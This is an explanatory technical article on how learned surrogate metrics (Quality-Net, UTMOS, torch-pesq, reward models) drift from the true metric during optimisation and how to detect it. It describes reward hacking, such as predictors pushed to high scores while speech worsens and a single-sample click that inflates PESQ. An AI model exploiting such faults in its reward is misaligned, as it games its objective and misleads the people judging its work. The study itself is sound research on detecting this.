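# Detecting drift between a learned surrogate and the true metric during optimisation

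## Why metrics are replaced by learned surrogates and how optimisation misleads them

A learned surrogate is a neural network that predicts the score another procedure would give, such as a counting algorithm, a long signal-processing formula or a panel of human listeners. Engineers build one when they want a model to do well on a score that cannot be used directly in training. They fit the network to examples of outputs and their scores, then train the model to raise the network's prediction. This works while the prediction and the real score move together, but over a long enough run the prediction tends to keep climbing while the real score stalls or drops.

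Drift occurs when that mismatch grows during a run. Researchers try to detect it by computing the real score on samples of current outputs, checking whether the two scores still rank outputs similarly, measuring how far outputs have moved from the surrogate's training data, or seeing whether several surrogates disagree. They can also train the surrogate from the start to give unfamiliar outputs low scores.

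### Metrics without a usable gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how much a tiny change in each parameter would change the objective. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the objective. This requires an objective that responds to tiny changes in the parameters, which many useful scores don't do.

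Edit distance, the simplest case, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Developers commonly use it to grade systems that read text in photographs. Suppose a sign reads "house" and the model reads "horse", a distance of 1. For the third letter, the model gives "r" a probability of 0.55 and "u" 0.45. A training step raises "u" to 0.49, but the model still outputs the likelier letter, "r", so the distance stays at 1. Once "u" passes 0.50, the model outputs "house" and the distance drops to 0. Edit distance is therefore a step function of the model's probabilities, with a gradient that is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (Patel, 2023) attributes the problem to this discrete range and to the usual implementation by dynamic programming,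 which fills in a table of distances between ever longer pieces of the two strings. *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler, 2026) describes the same plateaus in scores for rainfall maps, which involve thresholding the rain and counting separate patches of it.

The usual workaround is a proxy loss, a smooth function designed for another purpose. For text reading it is often cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right letter. In the example, cross-entropy on the third letter falls from 0.80 to 0.71 while the edit distance doesn't change. It keeps falling after the reading is correct, from 0.67 at probability 0.51 to 0.01 at probability 0.99, although the edit distance can't improve any further. Patel objects that a proxy can give reasonable results and still lead the model to improve in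 the wrong places.

Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) compares a processed recording with a clean original to predict the processed version's mean opinion score, which is the average rating a panel of listeners would give it (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025, *Navigating PESQ*). The International Telecommunication Union published PESQ as a standard in 2001 and deleted it as out of date on 5 January 2024. Researchers still use it, and Torcoli and colleagues found more than 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ in 2024, compared with little more than 100 for its successor.

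The algorithm aligns the two recordings, converts both into something like perceived loudness in each frequency band, measures the differences and maps their total onto a rating scale. Most of that arithmetic is smooth, but the rules that imitate human hearing are not. Martín-Doñas, Gomez and colleagues describe several in *A Deep Learning Loss Function based on the Perceptual Evaluation*. A loudness difference counts only to the extent that it exceeds a quarter of the softer signal's loudness, because loud sounds mask small differences. So if a band has loudness 8 in the clean recording and 9 in the processed one, the difference is 1, the threshold is 2, and the disturbance is zero. Lowering the processed band from 9 to 8.9 brings it closer to the clean recording, but the disturbance stays at zero, so the gradient is zero too. A separate ratio, which weighs added noise more heavily than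 missing speech, is set to zero below 3 and capped at 12. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HAMMER*, note that these dead zones, thresholds and caps can stall training or make it unstable.

The case for a learned surrogate is still weaker for PESQ than for edit distance, because PESQ's steps are known and an engineer can write a differentiable version by hand. In tests by Torcoli and colleagues, one open implementation, torch-pesq, differed from the reference code by 0.14 points (root mean square), with a largest gap of about half a point. Chen and colleagues smoothed the remaining hard rules and reached a PESQ of 3.69 on VoiceBank+DEMAND, a standard test set of noisy speech, without a learned surrogate. PESQ therefore no longer strictly needs one, and it matters here mostly because it produced a well-described early failure. The case for a surrogate is stronger for measures such as human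 ratings, which have no formula to smooth.

### Fitting and freezing a surrogate

M is the true metric, the score we want to raise, and S is the surrogate. Higher scores are always better, so for edit distance M is minus the distance. A task model with parameters θ turns an input x into an output z, such as a cleaned recording or a string of letters. M usually also needs a reference to compare z with, such as the clean recording, but the notation omits this reference.

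The first step is ordinary regression. Collect outputs z₁ to zₙ, compute M on each, and choose the parameters of S to minimise the average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(S(z_i)-M(z_i)\big)^2$$

Only values of M enter this formula. As Patel points out, the gradients of M need not even exist.

The second step freezes S, attaches it to the output of the task model, and updates θ so that the predicted score goes up:

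$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z S(z)$$

Here η is the step size, and ∇S is the direction of change in the output that increases S fastest. The whole method depends on ∇S, but the regression fitted S only to the values of M at n points, not to the slopes of M. Assuming the slopes also match is usually reasonable close to the data, but the fit does not guarantee it.

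*Learning Surrogate Losses* (Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) handles metrics that can only be computed over a whole batch of predictions. It passes each prediction and its target through one network, averages the results, and uses a second network to turn the average into a loss. *MetricOpt* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) learns a "value function" that maps a small set of a model's adjustable parameters to the metric, without using the model's outputs.

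The optimiser is whatever process changes outputs to raise S, such as the gradient update above, an evolutionary search, reinforcement learning (which tries variations and makes the high-scoring ones more likely), or simply picking the best of many samples. The training distribution is the distribution of outputs on which S was fitted to values of M. Each update to the task model changes the distribution of its outputs, and the trajectory is the sequence of these distributions over the run. An out-of-distribution query is a request for S to score an output unlike those it was fitted on. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as the first puts more weight on outputs that are rare under the second.

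Developers train language models with reward models, which are surrogates for human preference. The true metric is what people would say if asked, which is slow and expensive to find out. This is a second reason to use a surrogate, besides missing gradients. Reinforcement learning can work from scores alone, and some researchers have used it on PESQ directly, but it needs far more scores than a panel of people can supply.

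### Quality-Net

Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, applied the two steps to speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. Their surrogate for PESQ was a convolutional network called Quality-Net. They mixed 300 clean utterances from the TIMIT speech corpus with ten kinds of noise at five levels to make 15,000 noisy recordings, added recordings that an enhancement model had already cleaned, and computed PESQ on the training data. They then attached the frozen Quality-Net to an enhancement model already trained conventionally on squared error, and trained that model further to bring the predicted score as close as possible to the maximum.

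They took two precautions. The enhancement model could only multiply the noisy spectrogram by values between 0 and 1, so it could turn parts of the sound down but not add any. They also constrained Quality-Net so that a small change in the spectrogram could not produce a large change in the predicted score.

Quality-Net worked very well at first. Its gradient raised PESQ on the validation set within a few iterations (each an update on one small batch), when more training on squared error no longer did. On the noisy Voice Bank corpus, PESQ rose from 2.529 with squared error to 2.713 with Quality-Net, while a standard measure of intelligibility barely changed (0.935 to 0.932). The improvement was also audible: fifteen listeners compared pairs of recordings from the TIMIT test set and significantly preferred the Quality-Net versions.

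In the discussion at the end of their article, Fu and colleagues report that the gradient direction was correct only for the first few iterations. After that, the true PESQ scores began to fall while the predicted scores kept rising. The article does not give the size of the fall or the iteration at which it began. The published gains were still possible because PESQ is easy to compute, so the researchers could track the true score on a validation set and keep a model from before the decline. If M had been a listening panel, they would not have had those scores to track.

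Their explanation is that Quality-Net's training data included no speech from the updated model. The data did include enhanced speech from the same type of network, so they probably covered the start of the trajectory fairly well. They included nothing from further along. Regression constrains S only where there are data, and elsewhere, as Quarenghi and colleagues warn, an emulator can return arbitrary gradients. The smoothness constraint doesn't help much, because it limits how steep S can be but doesn't make the slope point the right way.

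The optimiser moves towards outputs where S is high, so it favours those that S overrates over those it underrates, even if S is too low about as often as it is too high. If S = M + e, where e is the surrogate's error, the gradient of S is the gradient of M plus the gradient of e. Early in the run, M has plenty of room to improve and its gradient dominates. Once the easy gains are gone, the gradient of e makes up most of the gradient of S.

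In an invented example, the output is a single number z and the true metric is M(z) = 2z − z², which peaks at z = 1. The training data are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The best straight-line surrogate is roughly S(z) = 1.5z + 0.04, which is never wrong by more than about 0.04 within the data, so it is an excellent fit by any ordinary test. The next step is for an optimiser to maximise S.

| z | S, predicted | M, true |
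|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (edge of the data) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 3.04 | 0.00 |

S is useful well past the edge of its data, since every step up to z = 1 really does raise M. After that each step lowers M, and nothing in the S column gives any sign of it. The stretch from z = 1 onward, with S rising and M falling, is overoptimisation. (A straight line is a crude surrogate and a neural network can bend, but only its training data could teach it to bend in the right place.)

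Fu and colleagues compare this result to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. One common way to find such an input is to follow the network's gradient with respect to its input. Step two does the same, so it can mislead the network without an attacker.

Patel and Matas, in *FEDS* (2021), report the same weakness in a learned edit-distance surrogate, which they say often fails and makes training noisy. In speech, *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing* (2020) restates the Quality-Net finding and builds on *MetricGAN* (2019), which keeps re-estimating the surrogate as the enhancement model changes.

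### Learned speech predictors in 2026

Neural networks such as NISQA, DNSMOS and UTMOS act as surrogates for human judgements of speech quality. They predict a mean opinion score from a recording without needing a clean reference, and developers increasingly use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained speech generators this way in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*. When they optimised for a single predictor, its score rose towards the maximum, but ratings from independent automatic judges and a human listening test got worse.

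Some of the difficulty exists before any optimisation. Asonitis and colleagues measured how often a predictor gives the higher score to whichever of two clips listeners prefer. UTMOSv2, one of the strongest, did so 90% of the time on older synthetic speech full of audible defects, but only 53% of the time on clean commercial speech, where guessing gets 50%. A good part of this drop is due to listeners disagreeing about the clean clips, on which two random halves of the same panel agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Unfamiliar data may also contribute, since most of these predictors learned from degraded audio.

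Alavi and Williamson (2026) came closer to measuring drift in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, which tested how far an optimiser can push a predictor's score without making the speech better. For each of four published predictors, they trained five search programs to raise its score through small changes of a fixed size, then tested them on 500 utterances. A result counted as a hack if the predicted score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure (of intelligibility, distortion, similarity to the original or errors in an automatic transcript) got worse by more than a set margin. They compared each altered clip with an unaltered version that had gone through the same processing, because the processing itself shifts the scores.

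| Predictor | Hacked utterances, mean of five searches | Worst of the five | Mean rise in predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6% | 91.6% | +0.954 |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5% | 25.2% | +0.191 |
| DNSMOS | 13.6% | 20.0% | +0.124 |
| UTMOS | 5.7% | 7.6% | +0.144 |

The spread is very wide, and Alavi and Williamson say that accuracy on familiar data does not predict how the predictors rank. This is a problem because published correlation with human ratings is one of the main criteria people use to choose a reward. The low figures are also uncertain. In a related experiment against one fixed predictor, five searches that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on anywhere from 0% to 38% of utterances, so one failed search is weak evidence that a predictor cannot be exploited. The search was also mild. By other automatic measures, the damage to SSL-MOS's hacked clips was marginal,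 and there was no listening test. UTMOS's 5.7% therefore applies to this kind of search at this strength, and a longer or less restricted optimisation could mislead UTMOS more.

Alavi and Williamson then ran the experiment that most resembles the Quality-Net one. They took a small enhancement model (2.6 million parameters) already trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with SSL-MOS as the reward. They left out the KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalises a model for moving away from its starting distribution, so any protection against reward hacking had to come from the reward itself. After 2,500 steps, the reward had risen by 0.263 points and PESQ had fallen by 0.226. The PESQ result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.170 over three runs. The fall in signal-to-distortion ratio is much more reliable, at 6.1 decibels with a standard deviation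 of 1.4.

PESQ is only a check here, because SSL-MOS stands in for human opinion, and PESQ is itself imperfect. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners generally preferred enhancement models trained without a PESQ term. Still, selecting outputs for high predicted scores was enough to reproduce the 2019 pattern, even though the optimiser never used the surrogate's gradient. The other learned predictors did not reliably reveal the problem. On the enhanced speech, DNSMOS fell by 0.075, but UTMOS rose by 0.018 and NISQA rose by 0.335, more than the reward itself.

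## What drift is: errors of value, order and gradient

If Pₜ is the distribution of the task model's outputs after t updates, drift is growth in the error of a frozen surrogate S over Pₜ as t increases. Neither S nor the metric M changes during a run, so the difference S(z) − M(z) stays the same for any particular output z. The error over Pₜ grows only because the outputs change.

The surrogate S can give the wrong value, rank outputs in the wrong order, or send the optimiser in the wrong direction. It can be good in one of these respects and bad in another, so a check for one kind of error can miss the others.

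### Three definitions

The value error is the average gap between the two scores on current outputs:

$$V_t=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_t}\big[S(z)-M(z)\big]$$

A positive value means S overstates how good the outputs are. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in this average, so researchers often report the mean absolute gap as well.

The order error is the share of pairs of current outputs that S ranks the opposite way from M:

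$$O_t=\Pr_{z,z'\sim P_t}\big[(S(z)-S(z'))(M(z)-M(z'))<0\big]$$

It is 0 for a perfect ranking, about 0.5 for guessing and 1 for an exactly reversed ranking. (Without ties, Kendall's tau is 1 − 2Oₜ.)

A gradient error occurs when a step that raises the surrogate S fails to raise the true metric M. If M is smooth, a small step along ∇S raises M when the dot product ∇S·∇M is positive and lowers it when the product is negative. For a step-like metric such as edit distance, the workable test is to compare the average of M over many outputs before and after a step.

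Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, study surrogates for slow simulations and measure gradient error as the length of ∇S − ∇M. They show that following S still improves the true objective as long as this length is smaller than the length of ∇M. The proof takes one line. Written for a score we want to raise, it is:

$$\nabla M\cdot\nabla S=\|\nabla M\|^2+\nabla M\cdot(\nabla S-\nabla M)\;\ge\;\|\nabla M\|\big(\|\nabla M\|-\|\nabla S-\nabla M\|\big)$$

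Because ∇M shrinks towards zero near a peak of M, even a gradient error of constant size eventually breaks this condition.

### How the errors come apart

If S equals a smooth M throughout some region, it has none of these errors there. Otherwise, it can have some of them without the others.

Suppose the surrogate is S = M/2 + 3, where M is the true metric. The value error may be very large, but S ranks every pair correctly and its gradient points the same way as that of M, at half the length. Any smooth function that always increases with M also preserves the ranking and the gradient's direction. Such a surrogate is adequate for improving the outputs even if its values can't be used to report how good they are.

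Now suppose M(z) = 2z − z² and S adds a fine ripple, S(z) = M(z) + 0.01 sin(1000z). S is never wrong by more than 0.01, and it misorders only about 4% of pairs when outputs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. But the slope of S is that of M, about 1 in this range, plus a term that swings between −10 and 10, so S slopes the wrong way at nearly half of all points there.

Real networks can have a milder version of this problem, because fitting values alone does not fix the network's shape between data points. Bian and Xie found that the error of their networks did not vanish even as they shrank the region around the data. They normally trained on both values and estimated gradients of the true objective, and 70.3% of the steps their surrogate proposed passed a check against that objective. When they removed the gradient term from the training loss, 14.8% passed. This remedy needs a metric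 smooth enough that its slopes can be estimated from differences between nearby values, which rules out edit distance.

Order can also be wrong when the gradient is right. Suppose S equals M for quiet recordings and M + 0.5 for loud ones. The gradient is correct for every recording, so gradient training is unaffected. But someone who uses S to pick the best of many samples will choose a loud recording over a quiet one that is up to 0.5 better.

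How much an error matters therefore depends on how the optimiser uses the surrogate. Gradient training uses only the surrogate's gradient, while best-of-many selection uses only its ranking. Value error mostly misleads the person reading the score, although it can do more damage if the score is also used to decide when to stop. In Bian and Xie's main experiment, their basic method solved 67 of 117 test problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a surrogate was used to propose extra candidates, which were kept only if they passed a check against the true objective. With the same network and training procedure, it solved 65 when the surrogate's gradient replaced the method's own.

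### A worked example

The invented example from the introduction has one output, z, with M(z) = 2z − z². The surrogate is the least-squares line on data spread evenly over 0 to 0.5. On that interval the best line for z² is 0.5z − 0.042, so the best line for M is

$$S(z)=2z-(0.5z-0.042)=1.5z+0.042$$

The value error at z is S − M = z² − 0.5z + 0.042. The slope of S is always 1.5, and the slope of M is 2 − 2z.

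Order error involves at least two outputs, so suppose the model's outputs at each stage are spread evenly between z − 0.1 and z + 0.1. For two outputs a < b, M(b) − M(a) = (b − a)(2 − a − b). S always scores b higher, so it misorders the pair exactly when a + b > 2.

| z (centre of the outputs) | S | M | Value error | Slope of M | Misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0% |
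| 0.7 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.2 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 0.75 | 1.54 | −1.0 | 100% |

(The S, M and value-error columns are for an output exactly at z.)

The value error starts growing as soon as the optimiser leaves the data. By z = 0.9 it is 0.40, nearly ten times what it was at the edge, yet the direction is still right and M is still rising. An engineer who stopped the run when the value error reached 0.1 would be at z = 0.6, where M is 0.84, and would give up most of the available improvement. A threshold of 0.4 would work almost perfectly here, but nobody could choose it for that reason without already knowing M.

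The order error, by contrast, stays at zero up to z = 0.9, reaches 12.5% at 0.95 and passes 50% at the peak, so it gives little warning and then a very clear signal. Noise could easily hide that signal. Outputs with z between 0.9 and 1.1 differ in M by at most 0.01, so if M were a noisy human rating, no practical number of ratings would reveal the change in order there.

The choice of pairs also matters. Suppose an output at z = 1.3 is compared with one from the start of the run, at z = 0.5. Their z values sum to 1.8, so S ranks them correctly: M is 0.91 for the later output and 0.75 for the earlier one. M has been falling since z = 1, but a comparison with the starting model won't show a loss until z passes 1.5.

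For z above 0.25, the gradient error is 2z − 0.5, which exceeds the slope of M once z passes 0.625. Bian and Xie's condition therefore guarantees progress only up to z = 0.625, although progress continues to z = 1. The condition is conservative because it allows for an error in the worst possible direction. In one dimension, an error in the slope does no harm until the slope changes sign.

They also show that the gradient error at any point is at most the largest gradient error on the data, plus the distance to the nearest data point times a constant that limits how quickly the slopes of M and S can change. Here the largest error on the data is 0.5 and the slope of M changes by 2 per unit, so the bound is 0.5 + 2(z − 0.5), which equals the actual error, 2z − 0.5. For a real metric, the constant is usually unknown.

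### Accurate values with poor gradients

Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, found that a surrogate's accuracy in value can differ from its accuracy in gradient in practice. One task was to draw a rotated box around each word in a photograph. The metric was intersection over union, the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. They took a detector already trained with a conventional loss and trained it further on a learned surrogate of this metric.

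They compared three sets of training data for the surrogate: randomly distorted copies of correct boxes, the detector's own boxes, and both together. In every case they kept refitting the surrogate as the detector changed. On the detector's boxes, the two surrogates fitted to data that included such boxes had roughly a tenth of the value error of the one fitted only to distorted copies.

| Data for the surrogate | Value error | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
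|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate (conventional loss) | | 71.21% | 84.71% | 77.37% |
| Random boxes | high | 66.97% | 84.71% | 74.81% |
| Detector's own boxes | low | 70.92% | 86.60% | 77.98% |
| Both | low | 76.79% | 84.93% | 80.66% |

Recall is the share of words the detector finds, precision is the share of its boxes that are right, and F1 combines the two. The two surrogates with low value error raised F1 by 0.6 and 3.3 points, so Patel and colleagues could not have decided which to use from value error alone.

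They conclude that the gradients from the detector's own boxes were not useful, which is slightly too strong for this task because F1 did rise a little. Their edit-distance experiment supports the conclusion better. A surrogate fitted only to a text reader's own outputs approximated edit distance well, but training the reader on it did not improve the reader. With randomly altered words added to the surrogate's data, its average error fell below 0.2 edits. Total edit distance then dropped on all seven test sets, by 10–40% for the simpler of two readers and 2–21% for the stronger one.

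Patel and colleagues attribute the failure to the surrogate overfitting to the model's own outputs and losing accuracy elsewhere. An invented case with two features shows how that can happen. Let M = z₁ − z₂, and suppose every output so far has z₂ = 0. The surrogate S = z₁ + 5z₂ then matches M on all the data, so it ranks every pair correctly. But the gradient of S is (1, 5) and the gradient of M is (1, −1). Their dot product is −4, so the optimiser's first step makes M worse. Random examples help because they include outputs with other values of z₂.

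This evidence is indirect because Patel and colleagues inferred the quality of the gradients from whether the model improved, which also depends on details such as the step size. The table gives one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. A model's own output is not always a poor source, since Patel later got good results from it alone by skipping samples on which the surrogate's error was large.

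### Selection error

A surrogate can overrate the winning output even when nothing has drifted. Suppose n candidates all have the same true metric M, and the surrogate S scores each as M plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. S is right on average, but the candidate with the highest S is the one with the largest error.

The expected size of that error follows from a short calculation, which Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, sets out. The largest of n standard normal draws is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Here Φ is the normal distribution function and φ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and its mean is

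$$\kappa_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

If a surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the largest of n errors averages 1.54 standard deviations for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. If a PESQ surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the recording it scores highest among 1,000 equally good ones will look about 0.65 points better than it is, on average, even though the pool of candidates hasn't changed.

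Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. It is smaller when the candidates' true values differ, because the winner's lead is then partly real. With three candidates and estimation errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average if all three are equally good, by 0.54 if their true values are 1.0 apart, and by 0.21 if they are 2.0 apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). The original article understated the last two as 0.22 and 0.05.

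*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to language models that propose several changes to a system and keep the one that measures best. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The measured gain of the best of n candidates then exceeds its true gain by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n+\mathbb{E}[c]$$

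where c is any bias that the candidates' measurements share. The first term is selection error. Drift can enter through the second, since a surrogate that overrates a whole region adds a bias to every candidate in it.

Without drift, the winner is truly better than a typical candidate by h²σκₙ on average. With σ = 1, h² = 0.5 and n = 100, it measures 2.51 above the average but is really about 1.25 above it. Although half of the apparent gain is false, choosing from more candidates still raises M. After enough drift, however, choosing a higher S lowers M.

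Selection can still do damage when most candidates are worse than the system they would replace. In the same paper's example, a single change truly lowers the score by d, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of d. A rule that accepts only measured improvements will usually reject this change. When the rule does accept it, the measurement is too high by 1.53d on average, so a loss of d looks like a gain of about 0.5d.

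To separate the two effects, an engineer can compute M on a random sample of the candidates instead of on the winner. If S is unbiased over the pool, the average gap between S and M on that sample is about zero, however much S overrates the winner. Scoring the winner again with S gives no new information, because a frozen network returns the same number. Scoring it with a second surrogate, fitted to separate data, removes the part of the error that comes from noise in the first surrogate's data.

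Splitting the data doesn't remove errors that both surrogates share. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this with an example much like the one above. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as a treatment t goes from 0 to 1 − ε, then drops back to 0 at t = 1. They fit a line through the origin to unlimited data spread evenly over the range. With ε = 0.01, the mean squared error is about 0.003. The fitted line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts 0.995 but the true outcome is 0. A second fit on fresh data gives the same line, so it has the same error.

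In this example the optimiser stays within the range of the data. The line fails on a stretch that holds 1% of the observations, too few to affect the fit much. Drift can therefore occur even on outputs that appear in the surrogate's training data, if they are rare there.

Bastani and colleagues use "winner's curse" for both kinds of error, and they show that the confusion is common. In a decade of *Management Science*, they found 55 papers that optimised decisions with a fitted model. Of these, 53 also used a model to judge the result, and 25 of those justified this by citing the model's accuracy. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. Judging the assignments with a fitted model still produced apparent employment gains of around 60%. The real assignment methods may still work, and the team behind one has since established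 gains with estimates that don't depend on a model.

### Faults in the true metric

Value, order and gradient errors are all defined relative to the true metric M, which is assumed to be correct. If M rewards bad outputs, optimising the surrogate S will give poor results even when S matches M perfectly.

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, built a speech enhancement model to demonstrate this. They trained it only to maximise torch-pesq, the differentiable version of PESQ. On VoiceBank-DEMAND its true PESQ was 3.82, against 2.78 for the same network trained on squared error and 1.97 for the unprocessed noisy speech. Other measures collapsed. POLQA, the successor to PESQ, fell from 3.11 for the noisy speech to 1.46, and the signal-to-distortion ratio went from 8.4 to −19.8 decibels. Ten audio experts rated the model's output, which contained high-pitched artefacts,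 below the noisy recordings it was supposed to clean.

A second experiment needed no trained model. De Oliveira and colleagues changed only the first sample of each noisy recording, replacing it with a very large number that produced a loud click. PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024. The click upsets the step that matches the loudness of the two recordings, so the algorithm underestimates the noise. PESQ then misses the click itself, because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero. Comparing S with M cannot catch either failure, because the true PESQ did rise.

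The fault also appears in less extreme systems. In the 2026 listening study by de Oliveira and colleagues, twelve audio experts compared three versions of one enhancement model, trained with no PESQ term, a moderate one or a strong one. True PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND was 2.91, 3.56 and 3.73 respectively, but the listeners ranked the versions in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry model of their preferences gave the versions strengths of 0.534, 0.371 and 0.095. In this model, the chance that one version beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two, so listeners would prefer the version with no PESQ term to the one with the strong term about 85% of the time.

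If M is PESQ, these are faults in M. If M is the listeners' opinion, they are drift, because PESQ is itself a hand-written surrogate, and the PESQetarian is a case of overoptimisation. A network trained to imitate PESQ is then a surrogate for a surrogate. A program can check the network against PESQ with very little computation, but only a listening test can check PESQ against the listeners' opinion.

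The 2026 study also compared a surrogate's predictions with true PESQ. The surrogate was trained alongside SEMamba, another of the study's enhancement models, using only VoiceBank-DEMAND. The researchers tested its predictions on that dataset and on EARS-WHAM, a harder dataset it had not been trained on.

| Speech | VoiceBank-DEMAND: predicted | True PESQ | EARS-WHAM: predicted | True PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
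| Unprocessed, noisy | 2.45 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| SEMamba trained without the surrogate | 3.26 | 3.35 | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| SEMamba trained with the surrogate | 3.34 | 3.42 | 1.75 | 2.16 |

For the model trained with the surrogate, the value error goes from −0.08 on familiar data to −0.41 on unfamiliar data. The surrogate still puts the three averages in the right order on both datasets, including the reversal on EARS-WHAM, where training with the surrogate made PESQ slightly worse. It misjudges the amount of improvement badly, though: on EARS-WHAM it predicts a gain of 0.14 over the noisy speech, and the true gain is 0.92. (Averages in the right order don't guarantee that the surrogate ranks individual recordings correctly.)

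The errors on enhanced speech are negative, whereas an optimiser exploiting the surrogate would tend to produce positive ones. The researchers attribute the errors to the surrogate's small and narrow training set. These are out-of-distribution errors rather than drift, because the recordings changed without an optimiser moving the outputs.

Drift and a faulty metric can also occur in the same run. In a further experiment in *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira and colleagues directly adjusted the audio samples of six noisy recordings for 25,000 steps to raise torch-pesq. Average torch-pesq rose from 1.89 to 4.40, while average true PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76. The value error therefore grew from −0.02 to 0.64, exceeding the largest gap that Torcoli and colleagues found on ordinary recordings. For some recordings, true PESQ eventually fell while torch-pesq kept improving. POLQA fell from 3.46 to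 2.73, and the results sounded worse than their PESQ scores suggested.

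## Checking outputs against the true metric during a run

The most direct way to detect drift is a spot-check, in which the engineer computes the true metric M on some of the current outputs and compares it with the surrogate's score S. The drift a spot-check can reveal depends on which outputs the engineer checks, how many, and how often.

### Evolution control

Engineers who design parts by evolutionary search have faced these choices for decades. The search keeps a population of candidate designs, makes altered copies of them and selects the best-scoring copies as parents of the next generation. In this field, the usual problem with M is that it is slow to compute, not that it lacks a gradient. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, gives the example of three-dimensional airflow simulations, which can take more than ten hours per design.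 A surrogate avoids most of these simulations, but Jin warns that a search that uses only the surrogate will very likely settle on a false optimum, a design that scores best on S but not on M.

The remedy is evolution control, in which the search computes M for some candidates and uses S for the rest. Individual-based control computes M for a few candidates in every generation. Generation-based control computes M for every candidate in certain generations and for none in the others.

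The true metric M can be computed on a fixed or an adaptive schedule. A fixed schedule, such as every fifth generation, does not adjust to changes in the surrogate's accuracy during a run, and Jin cites a study in which large surrogate errors made a search with such a schedule oscillate strongly. An adaptive schedule computes M more often when the surrogate S has recently been less accurate. *Approximate Fitness Functions*, a patent by Jin and Sendhoff (2006), bases the schedule on "local fidelity", the surrogate's accuracy in the region where the current population lies, which is also the right quantity for detecting drift.

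Within a generation, the search can compute M for randomly chosen candidates or for the ones that S scores highest. Jin cites one comparison of several strategies in which checking the top-scored candidates worked best. Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, got a less favourable result. They tried four kinds of individual-based control on three standard test functions of ten variables, with 1,200 computations of M per run and 20 runs of each method. Their "best strategy" produced 12 offspring per generation and computed M for the 6 that S scored highest. The other 6 could still become parents on the strength of their surrogate scores. On the simplest function, a smooth bowl, this was the only one of the four methods that did not significantly beat a search with no surrogate at all. (The differences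 among the four methods were not significant.)

The most reliable method was "pre-selection", which produced 24 offspring, computed M for the 12 that S scored highest, and chose parents only from those 12. On the Ackley function, which has many local optima, pre-selection beat the search without a surrogate in almost all 20 runs, while the results of the other methods varied widely. Pre-selection was probably more reliable because a candidate that S overrates wastes one computation of M but can't become a parent on its surrogate score alone. Computing M for every candidate the optimiser keeps is a strong safeguard if there is enough compute to do it.

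### Random and top-scored outputs

A random sample of current outputs estimates the value error well but is much worse at finding rare failures. If 1% of outputs exploit a fault in S, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample needs 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the optimiser picks the candidate with the highest S score from many, most of its picks may come from that 1%.

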